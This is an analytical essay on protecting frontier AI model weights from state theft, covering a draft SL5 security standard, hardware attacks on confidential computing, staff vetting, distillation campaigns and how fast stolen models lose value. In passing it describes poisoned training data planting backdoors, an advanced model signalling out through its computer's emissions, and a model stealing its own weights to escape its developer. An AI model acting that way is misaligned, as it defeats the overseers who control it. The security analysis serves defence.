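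Arguments for government involvement have since become more urgent in tone. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, though the public record does not support so strong a claim. In the same period, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

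A government has intelligence about foreign spies, legal powers to investigate staff, and money that doesn't have to earn a commercial return. In terms of the break-even rule, it could reduce the probability of theft more than a company could, and it has more reason to count losses to the whole country. One commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay thought a company probably couldn't stop state attacks without help from a state, but added that even the NSA and CIA haven't fully managed to detect spies among their own staff. Ladish and Heim cite the Manhattan Project as a security failure.

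Hendrycks and colleagues object that a national project built to survive an attack would provoke one, because satellites could easily find a large desert compound full of AI chips and China would have reason to attack it before it produced superintelligence. They add that many of the researchers the project needed would be Chinese nationals. Katzke and Futerman used game theory to study a race to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*, which the Washington Examiner summarises in *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They concluded that such a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

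These objections apply mainly to a project that openly seeks dominance. A government could instead vet staff, share intelligence and pay for secure data centres while private companies kept control of their models. China might still find this threatening, but less threatening than a declared attempt to build superintelligence first.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Strong security can also keep outsiders from watching a project when they have good reason to. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily fortified race would invite panic, because rival governments would have to guess what was happening. *Against racing to AGI* raises a domestic risk, that a few people with exclusive access to a very capable model will use it to take power. The paper discusses this in the context of sabotage deterrence, but it seems at least as relevant to a secret national project, where fewer people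 would know what the model can do and be able to object to how its owners use it.

But protecting weights doesn't require hiding everything else. An inspector can test a model, read the company's risk assessments and question its staff without being able to copy the weights. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. A spy could recruit these evaluators, so the company has to vet them and keep them away from the unencrypted weights. The arrangement helps only if the company can't dismiss them for reporting something unwelcome. A government that pays for SL5 protection could make such access a condition of the funding.

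## Whether the hardware, suppliers and staff around the weights can be trusted

A company that admits outside evaluators has to trust them, but it already has to trust its own engineers, the technicians who repair its servers and the firms that make its chips. Any of them could help a thief get round a limit on outgoing data. An engineer could carry the weights out on a disk, or a technician could attach a device that reads a server's memory.

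The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 is meant to close these routes. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to a US government catalogue of security controls. This first version covers only what a company has to start on years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a vetting programme. Reaching SL5 would also require most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

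### From the front door to the weights

The draft bases its building rules on those for the rooms where American agencies handle sensitive intelligence. Every computer on the isolated network has to be in such a room, called a Red Zone, whether in a data centre or a city office. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. They can't bring in phones or other wireless devices. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

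Computers also leak information through faint radio signals and changes in the power they draw, which a state might pick up from outside. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and their own power conditioning. The racks that hold the weights need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. A thief would probably struggle to collect a terabyte of weights this way, but an encryption key would be easier to collect because it is much smaller. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages out.

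The rule that weight enclaves run only signed code blocks an outsider's malware. It also blocks an employee's short script for copying the weights, unless a reviewer signs the script by mistake. The draft also bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, so engineers can't type in commands and see the results.

A thief who steals the encrypted disks that carry weights between buildings can't read them without the key. Two people must approve an operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee. The company can enforce dual approval by splitting a key so that no one person holds all of it.

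Other traffic between sites travels by cable. For nearby buildings, the draft requires hardened conduit with alarms. Over long distances the company relies mainly on encryption, so the draft uses two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. Crypto AG, a cipher-machine firm that two intelligence services secretly owned, shows the danger of relying on one manufacturer.

| Measure | Attack it answers | Attack it leaves open |
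|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Hacking in over the internet | Infected software or equipment that staff bring in |
| Weight enclave in one building | An intruder elsewhere on the company's network; interception of weights between sites | Misuse by people with authority over the enclave |
| Signed code only | Malware; an employee's own copying program | Flaws in code that reviewers approved |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Reading radio or power signals from outside; hidden transmitters | Anything a person carries out |
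| Two-person rules | One bribed or coerced employee | Two recruits, or one recruit and a careless colleague |
| Five tiers of vetting | Applicants with hidden debts or foreign ties | People with clean records whom a spy recruits later |
| Encryption devices from two makers | A flaw or back door in one maker's product | A flaw that both products share |
| Supplier checks and tamper protection | Counterfeit or altered parts | Alterations that inspectors can't recognise |

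### How confidential computing works

These measures don't settle what happens if a hacker takes over the operating system of the server that runs the model. An operating system can normally read everything in the server's memory, including the weights. Confidential computing takes that ability away, and the experts behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel's main processors with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's calculations. It works roughly like this:

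1. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the server. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's own operating system never receives.
2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode. From then on, data passing between it and the main processor is encrypted, as is data passing between GPUs.
3. The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report showing that they are genuine and in the expected state. This is called attestation.
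4. The owner of the weights checks the reports from a distance. Only after they pass does the GPU release the keys for the session, and the owner can then send the weights.
5. The GPU calculates with the weights and encrypts its results before they leave.

A hacker who controls the operating system should then see only scrambled data. But this protection depends heavily on the main processor, which protects the confidential virtual machine. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), that virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has full authority to configure the GPU. Someone who broke the main processor's protection could therefore read the weights before they reached the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on one multi-GPU Blackwell system, the server's ordinary software also assigns the GPUs and runs the switches that connect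 them.

Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect themselves. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the rest of the server from its memory before decrypting them. Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement because their memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require a trusted main processor.

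Published accounts disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they do, and that the older Hopper chips left it unprotected. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that the confidential mode on both generations controls who may read the memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow every calculation. If *CloakLM* is right, a thief who could probe the memory directly could read the weights. This attack would take much more skill than tapping a removable part, because the memory is inside the same package as the GPU, but Nvidia doesn't promise to prevent it.

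Signed code has a weakness here too. A hacker who controls the server might run approved operations in an unintended order that leaks data. For instance, one operation might copy weights into an area of memory that another operation sends out as results. The draft suggests making the chip check the order of operations, or merging operations into larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole. It leaves open whether either method would be practical for training and research.

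Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing adds a delay of 10 to 20% and that most companies run their models without it. They propose scattering the weights around the GPU's memory so that a thief who copies the memory can't easily reassemble the model. This causes almost no slowdown, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

### Cheap devices that defeat the protection

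The main processor's memory is easier to reach than the GPU's because it sits on removable modules. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. In 2025, two university teams used interposers to defeat confidential computing on servers with an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, puts the cost at $50 to $1,000.

A third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended this to the memory in current servers. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data in the same way, so the researchers could watch for repeated patterns and work out a secret key that Intel's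 processors use for attestation. With that key, they could sign reports for machines that had no protection. They also passed off a report from another computer's Nvidia GPU as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while appearing to run it in Nvidia's confidential mode.

Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Ars Technica) that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase.

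TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down to do so. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from parts costing about $159, that interferes with memory running at full speed. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the device, and can then do everything else remotely. The attack works because the processor encrypts its memory but cannot check that the data it reads back is up to date. The device discards certain updates, so the processor continues with old data that the attacker has prepared.

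On Intel's system, De Meulemeester and colleagues read another virtual machine's private memory and made a machine they controlled pass attestation as a trusted one. A stricter setting would block the memory read but not the false attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* had listed detection of replayed data among the system's basic properties only a month before The Hacker News reported the attack in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

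Some recent attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls a server's software can read protected memory on AMD processors, or forge attestation reports, by misdirecting data as the system starts up. *SKYFALL* describes another way for such an attacker to extract data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. These attacks are more awkward for chipmakers than the ones using interposers, because chipmakers promise to stop a hacker who controls the server.

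Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a widely used form of attestation checks a server's software but not which machine is at the other end. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a client can check a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

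Nobody used these attacks to steal a frontier model, but they suggest how a theft might work. If a company's systems send weights to any machine with a valid report, a thief could forge one and receive the weights. Chuang and colleagues recommend sending secrets only to listed processors in places known to be secure. That is easier for a company that owns its data centres than for one that rents servers around the world.

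### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' promises

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because its product doesn't claim to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It also told the researchers that it couldn't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of owning a server. TEE.fail had just broken Intel's protection, but Nvidia told Goodin that protections like it, along with physical controls, reduce the risk to Nvidia's GPUs.

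Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that this technology is supposed to withstand physical access. The chipmakers did exclude physical access in their documents, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud company running the server, whose staff can always touch the hardware.

An AI company with its own Red Zones is better placed than those customers. Confidential computing protects it against hackers who take over a server remotely, while its walls and guards keep interposers out. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of taking over a server's software and a separate 20% chance of getting someone to the rack. If it needs both, its chance of success is 4%. But some administrators have both kinds of access. If the state also has a 10% chance of recruiting one of them, its total chance rises to about 14%. The company could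 reduce that risk by ensuring that nobody who controls a server's software can also open its rack.

Companies that rent servers depend on the cloud provider for physical security, which Goodin describes as extremely robust at the largest providers. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a government could legally compel a provider to give it access to the hardware, a particular concern for data centres abroad.

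### Chips and data that arrive compromised

An attacker can avoid entering the data centre by altering equipment before it arrives. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their own attack could be carried out this way, by adding an interposer or swapping a memory module while a server is in transit. To counter such tampering, the draft standard calls for inspections, including X-rays and electrical tests. It also requires the company to keep an inventory of suppliers and pass its security rules down to their subcontractors.

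Under the draft, companies would test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them. Suppose a state has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000. Testing 100 chips gives about a 10% chance of including at least one altered chip, and testing 1,000 gives about a 65% chance. If the state alters only one chip, those chances fall to 1% and 10%. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, a test that checks whether the security features work would miss it if the chip behaves normally until it receives a secret signal.

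Buying from several suppliers limits the damage that any one of them can do, but AI companies have few suppliers to choose from. Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at about 92%. The American government has a programme of trusted chip factories that could make some parts, but private companies can use it only if they are working for the government.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that a back door added during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism. This is true of protections that run on the chip, such as encryption and code checks. But a shielded rack and a hardware limit on outgoing data are separate from the chip, so they would still restrict what it could send. The limit needs trustworthy parts too, though a slow cable is much easier to inspect than a processor with billions of transistors.

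An enemy can also contaminate the supply of training data. Someone could plant text or code that teaches a model to misbehave in certain situations, perhaps by overlooking a flaw when the company uses it to review security software. The draft requires companies to quarantine all outside data until automatic screening clears it, and to have people review what the screening flags. It says that even the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A compromised model could help someone steal the weights, though poisoned data is more obviously a tool for sabotage.

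### Staff with legitimate access

The draft gives every position one of five sensitivity levels. At every level, staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. From the third level up, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, the company also interviews them and their referees, and they must give notice of travel. The fifth level is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave. The company screens custodians again every 13 months, and staff in the least sensitive positions every 18.

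Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. A custodian must constantly supervise visiting technicians, who are the people most likely to have an excuse for opening a server.

The two-person rule may reduce the risk more than vetting does. In the earlier illustration, a foreign service had about a 2% chance each year of recruiting at least one of 20 people with access. Vetting that removed nine-tenths of the risk would cut this to 0.2%. A rule that forced the service to recruit two people would cut it to about 0.02%, even without better vetting. This assumes that the first recruit doesn't help to find another and that the second person pays attention. If the second person is distracted, one spy may be enough.

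Monitoring can catch people that vetting missed, but it also produces false alarms. If a company watches 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and its system wrongly flags 1% of the rest each year, investigators will have to clear about ten innocent people for every spy they find. That is manageable if an alarm only leads to questions. If each alarm stalled someone's career, monitoring would do more harm, and staff might stop reporting their own mistakes.

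Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. A company can use only the sources legally open to it, while a government can check a name against what its intelligence agencies know about foreign spies. Their draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. It leaves open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equal standard, and how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois will allow.

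The US government may help AI companies vet their staff. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. The journal also cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Companies may therefore worry that accepting help with vetting will lead to restrictions on their foreign staff.

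Government vetting isn't reliable either. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working for the FBI, and a CIA employee took the agency's hacking tools. Both agencies had far greater powers to investigate their staff than any company has. Better vetting would reduce the number of employees recruited as spies, but a company should still plan for having one. The CIA employee's unit also lacked basic security controls, which a company can install without the government's help.

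### Which gaps money can close

Some of these gaps would close if a company spent enough and started early. Others need a discovery, or permission from someone else.

| Gap | What it would take to close it | How a company could work around it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few shielded buildings and isolated networks | Money and several years of construction | Protect only the most dangerous models |
| AI chips that depend on the main processor | New chip designs, which take years | Keep attackers away from the servers |
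| Memory encryption that accepts old data | Research into doing it cheaply at large scale | The same physical security |
| Approved operations that leak data in combination | Research, though two methods look promising | Allow only a few thoroughly checked programs |
| Back doors from the chip factory | Better inspection, or access to trusted factories | Shielding and limits on outgoing data |
| Poisoned training data | A research breakthrough in detection | Use less outside data and review more of it by hand |
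| Long-distance links that a state might break | Unknown; government encryption devices may help | Put staff and computers on one site |
| Private vetting that misses spies | Government records and legal powers | Fewer people with access, and two-person rules |

One of the draft's three main open questions is whether even several certified encryption devices in a row can protect the long-distance links from a state. American agencies and their contractors can use devices certified to a higher standard, but Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether those would be enough. A state that broke a link could get into a network that everyone treats as isolated, though it would still have to get into an enclave. If research can't answer the question, the company can remove the links, but its engineers would then have to work where the weights are.

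The memory problem is partly about money. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier Intel design for personal computers had stronger protection, which Intel gave up when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. They think more research is needed to provide strong guarantees for that much memory. Intel's comment about cost suggests that the company knows how to provide better protection but doesn't think customers will pay for it.

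Customers in other markets pay for physical protection. In November 2026, AMD announced chips that resist sophisticated physical attacks (*AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a press release on TechPowerUp). The chips are for devices outside data centres and can't run a frontier model, but they show that a large chipmaker will build such protection when there is demand. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes hardware among the areas a national programme should fund, along with software, staff and facilities.

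Every research problem in the table has a workaround, which supports the optimist's case, but a doomer can reply that the workarounds depend on one another. Physical security makes up for weak chips, two-person rules make up for weak vetting, and both depend on a small group of custodians. A state that recruited two of them, or the person who designs their procedures, could defeat several protections at once. The workarounds also slow work down, so the last column gives more reason for doubt to anyone who already questions whether a company will accept the inconvenience.

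Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies that its Red Zones meet the rules, which is another weakness that money alone won't fix. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval. A manager whose employer is waiting to use a finished building will be under pressure to pass it.

Testing could settle some of this. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. Testers could try to steal dummy weights from one, some by posing as technicians or custodians. A successful theft would reveal a gap that the companies could fix before real weights were at risk, though a failed attempt would be weaker evidence of safety.

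## What a thief gains and how long it stays valuable

A rival can get much of a frontier model's ability without stealing its weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists three ways for a company with too few chips to keep up: improve its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copy their innovations, or train on the output of their models. If these work well enough, guarding the weights achieves little. A theft is worth only what it adds to what the rival would have had anyway, which varies greatly with the thief and the model.

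### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

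In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts.

In June, Anthropic made a bigger accusation, telling two US senators that operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might send, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba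 to 151 million exchanges between May and July (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026) and had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

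The advisory says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. This can't be right as written, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,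 published in the state-run Global Times, that the advisory offered no evidence. They also cite the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

The ministry is right about the technique, which the agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. But the ministry's defence doesn't address the fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes. For weight security, the legal dispute matters less than how much ability the student model gains.

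### What distillation copies and what it misses

A company can use a stronger model to write practice problems and solutions, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean training data and grade a weaker model's work. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes these four uses and explains why nobody can say exactly how much they help. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

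The volume is easier to estimate. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The institute used about 20 billion tokens of examples at the equivalent stage of training its Olmo 3 model. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

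More data doesn't always improve a student model, and Lambert notes that some teacher models' answers unexpectedly make it worse. In February Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. The judgement about DeepSeek is now out of date, because Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges from the company in two weeks of July.

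The clearest measurements come from companies that distil their own models. In its technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba compared two methods on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A student model that imitated a teacher model's saved answers scored 55.0%. When the student tried the problems itself and learned from the teacher's assessment of its attempts, it scored 74.4%. This took about a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

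Stolen weights give a thief a working model and also let them use the better distillation method freely. The teacher's most detailed feedback is the probability it gives to every possible next token, which a thief can see but customers generally can't. Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that a version of the method works without those probabilities, so this advantage isn't absolute. But a thief also has no accounts to lose and can read the reasoning that the developer hides from customers.

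Distillation also leaves a lot of training to do. The best models need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to generate its own attempts, and this takes most of the computing power. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, copied answers are most useful for getting started in an unfamiliar field, before a long process of further training.

Sources disagree about how closely a distilled model (the student) can match the original (the teacher). A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance and appear comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A student can overtake its teacher because it also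 learns from other sources. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized model was once better than its largest one, partly because the company had distilled the larger model well.

Distillation requires being able to query the model. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Safeguards on public models also make distillation harder. Z.AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results and switched to models it considered less protected. Someone who stole Fable's weights could remove those safeguards.

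Companies may also be able to restrict distillation of the models they sell. In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, almost as many as in the three campaigns disclosed in February combined, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. But distillers have adapted before. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely.

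Distillation therefore weakens the case for spending heavily to guard a model that has been on sale for months, but it does much less to weaken the case for guarding one that outsiders can't use.

### Secrets that fit in a person's head

A rival can also steal the methods behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say include techniques for designing and training models, improving them after the main training, and running them efficiently. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code, but participants in RAND's workshop thought even an idea as important as attention, the mechanism at the heart of most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

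A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who uses them. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from taking those methods to a new job. RAND's 20 experts rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. RAND mainly recommends dividing the knowledge into compartments and, at the highest security levels, restricting researchers' travel and communications. A company might reasonably choose level 4 security for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

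If the methods will leak anyway, the value of guarding the weights depends on what the thief can do with the methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. RAND also cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these two trends multiply the leader's effective computing power by about 15 each year.

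Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods that are a year out of date. Its effective computing power is then a thirtieth of the leader's, which puts it about 15 months behind (log 30 / log 15 = 1.26 years). If it stole all the leader's methods, it would still be about 10 months behind, because it would have only a tenth of the computing power. If it stole the leader's newest weights, it would have the leader's best model immediately.

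The calculation assumes that effective computing power determines a model's quality, so it may understate the effect of better methods. According to RAND, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of new algorithms and distillation. This comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, though, since analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

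Leaked methods reduce the value of weight security most against a rival with plenty of chips, data and engineers. They hardly reduce it against a terrorist group, which couldn't train a frontier model even with perfect instructions. A method may lose its value within weeks if rivals discover it independently, or it may stay useful for years.

Guarding the weights can also protect some methods. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects a thief to learn little from the weights beyond the model's architecture. But if a company had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief might be able to get the company's secrets by asking the model for them.

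### Why steal a model, and what it takes to run one

In a post described as hastily written, Banerjee considers the possible motives for a theft and finds profit one of the weaker ones. Russia, for example, has too few chips to undercut OpenAI's prices with a stolen OpenAI model, and OpenAI could respond by releasing its best model. The developer might also identify the stolen model by entering a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond to. A thief might sell a copy to another state for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts the weights would be worth much if free models were only a couple of months behind.

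The stronger motives are to remove the safeguards and use the model for weapons or surveillance, or to speed up the thief's own AI research. Someone might also publish the weights because they believe models should be free. Banerjee adds that a model could steal its own weights to escape its developer's control.

All of these require chips, but in very different numbers. Suppose that 16 chips can hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model and together produce 5,000 tokens a second. Suppose also that a research agent, an instance of the model that works on a task by itself, writes 50 tokens a second around the clock.

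| Use of the stolen model | Tokens a day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 research agents | 432 million | 16 |
| 5,000 research agents | 21.6 billion | 800 |
| A public service for many millions of users | 1 trillion | About 37,000 |

The numbers are invented and leave out the work of reading long documents, but they show the scale of the difference. A gang could rent 16 chips, so a shortage of chips offers little protection against misuse by a small group.

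China has a large shortage of computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries. Even so, if Colossus 2 could produce only a trillion tokens a day, 7% of that would be enough for about 16,000 of the research agents described above. The shortage might prevent China from offering a stolen model to hundreds of millions of people, but it wouldn't prevent a secret research programme from using one.

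It could still slow that programme down. Agents that do AI research have to test their ideas by training models, which takes far more chips than writing the code. If a thief ran 5,000 of these agents, most of them might have to wait for the same few machines.

Distillation partly avoids this shortage, because the American company's chips produce the answers. Anthropic argues that distillers still need advanced chips to work at scale, which is true of training a model on those answers. Export controls on chips therefore limit what a rival can do with stolen weights or copied answers, but don't make either worthless.

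### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model gives the thief the developer's best work as of the day the model was finished. If the thief's own models are *L* months behind the frontier, and the stolen model is *A* months old when the thief first runs it, the gain is

*L* − *A* months,

or nothing if *A* is larger than *L*. A thief who is eight months behind and gets a two-month-old model gains six months. If better security delays the theft until the model is seven months old, the gain is one month.

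The delay matters even more than this suggests, because the gain shrinks as the thief's own models improve. A six-month gain shrinks to zero over six months, averaging three months, while a one-month gain lasts one month and averages half a month. Multiplying the average gain by how long it lasts gives 18 for the early theft and 0.5 for the late one, so a five-month delay removes about 97% of the benefit.

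| How far the thief is behind | Gain from a two-month-old model | Gain from a seven-month-old model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | None |
| 8 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 10 months | 5 months |

In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone could download, were Chinese and trailed the best public American models by some months. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier estimated China's lag at about six months. If the lag was six months, a thief who took seven months to get an American model could by then have downloaded one at least as good for free.

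The size of the lag depends on the test and on which models are compared. CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on tests of abstract reasoning, and Lambert thinks the Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look closer than they are. The lag behind unreleased models is also longer. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, a rival six months behind the company's public models is ten months behind the unreleased one.

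The rapid ageing of models supports the doomers on one point, since an old model is hardly worth guarding from a rival state. But it also means that delaying each theft by half a year may be almost as good as preventing it, provided that the company eventually finds the intruder. Otherwise, a spy who copies every new model after two months keeps the thief only two months behind for as long as the access lasts.

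Some dangers of a stolen model last even after newer models overtake it. For example, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so. Its theft stops mattering only when equally dangerous models are freely available, or when other defences make its help useless.

### Models that speed up research

The calculation of how quickly a stolen model loses its value also assumes that the model doesn't help the thief build the next one. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford argues that distillation can improve the copier's starting point for later models, which already weakens that assumption. The assumption would be false if the stolen model could do much of the research needed to build the next one.

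Banerjee therefore thinks an unreleased model could be well worth stealing if it greatly accelerated AI research, and gives the hypothetical example of one that makes research five times faster. The thief from before is eight months behind, so without a theft it would build an equivalent model in month eight and work five times faster from then on. If it steals the model in month two, it reaches that speed six months earlier. In those six months it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed, and the lead this gives it over not stealing doesn't shrink after month eight, when it would have built its own version.

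| When the thief gets the model | Lasting gain from an ordinary model | Lasting gain if the model makes research five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | None after month 8 | 30 months of progress at the old speed |
| Month 7 | None after month 8 | 5 months of progress at the old speed |

A five-month delay still removes five-sixths of the gain, but it now saves the defender 25 months' worth of progress instead of five. If a chip shortage let the thief work only twice as fast, with or without the theft, the gain would be 12 months without the delay and 2 months with it. The table also assumes a constant speed-up, but each new model might accelerate research further, which would make an early theft even more valuable.

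The developer would have good reason to keep such a model for its own staff. Distillers then couldn't query it, and the developer could more easily impose a tight limit on outgoing data. But a state would also have more reason to use its rarest hacking tools and best-placed agents. Banerjee suggests that attackers may get only one chance, because companies would tighten security after discovering a theft, but wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many. A state that expected only one chance might leave today's models alone and wait for one that could do its research.

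## Whether security improves faster than AI capability

Companies are trying to strengthen their security while building models that can do AI research. If the security is ready first, the weights will be hardest for a state to steal when it wants them most. Otherwise, the company will have to guard the model with whatever defences it has.

### The exposure window

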